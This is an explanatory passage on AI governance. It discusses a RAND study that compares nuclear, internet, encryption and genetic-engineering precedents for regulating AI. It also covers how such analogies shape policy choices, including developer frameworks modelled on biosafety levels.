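Each side in this dispute has a favourite precedent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four precedents that people had already proposed for AI.

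| Analogy | What it emphasises | What it suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear technology** | Grave danger, and scarce materials that inspectors can track | An international agency, inspections and controls on materials | Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, fewer than President Kennedy feared |
| **The internet** | Little obvious danger at the start | Public funding, and open standards written by engineers | Rapid growth, with limited government control |
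| **Encryption** | Software that is easy to copy | Export controls and security reviews | Determined users got it anyway, and most controls ended |
| **Genetic engineering** | Serious danger from work that many laboratories can do | A temporary pause and expert guidelines | It worked for gene splicing in the 1970s but didn't prevent gene-edited babies in 2018 |

Vermeer finds no perfect match for AI and says the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI stays expensive and needs hardware that governments can monitor, he thinks nuclear controls are a useful guide. He considers internet governance a better guide if AI turns out to pose little risk, and the governance of genetic engineering a better guide if AI is both dangerous and cheap. He treats encryption mainly as a warning, because export limits encouraged companies to build deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers,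 and researchers were still finding security holes from that practice in 2023.

Vermeer's account of genetic engineering relies heavily on agreement among scientists. Wright's history of the same events gives more weight to commercial interests. If she is right, a pause on AI would need more than consensus about the danger. Vermeer also chose analogies that influential people were already using, so the table leaves out more ordinary technologies, such as boilers, medicines and aircraft, that most countries have far more experience regulating.

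The analogy people use for AI shapes which regulatory tools they choose, because it determines which features of AI they focus on. Someone who compares AI to uranium will look for a scarce material to control, settle on advanced chips, and favour inspections and export controls, which defence and trade officials already run. Someone who compares it to encryption will expect those controls to fail, because people can copy a finished model like any other file. Either can be right, depending on the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers under its control, but no order could have recalled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

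People can also choose an analogy because it supports the policy they already want. Vermeer notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear power as well as inspecting it. Mozilla, which makes open-source software, organised a statement calling for openness. Each position seems to suit the organisation behind it, so neither shows that the analogy came before the policy preference.

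The biosafety levels are better evidence that an analogy can shape a rule. Anthropic said it modeled its framework on the biosafety levels when it published it, and the framework has the same numbered levels, with stricter precautions at each one. Other developers adopted the general approach, often without the numbers or the name. When California and New York wrote the approach into law, legislators could vote for it without knowing that it descended from the 1976 containment rules.
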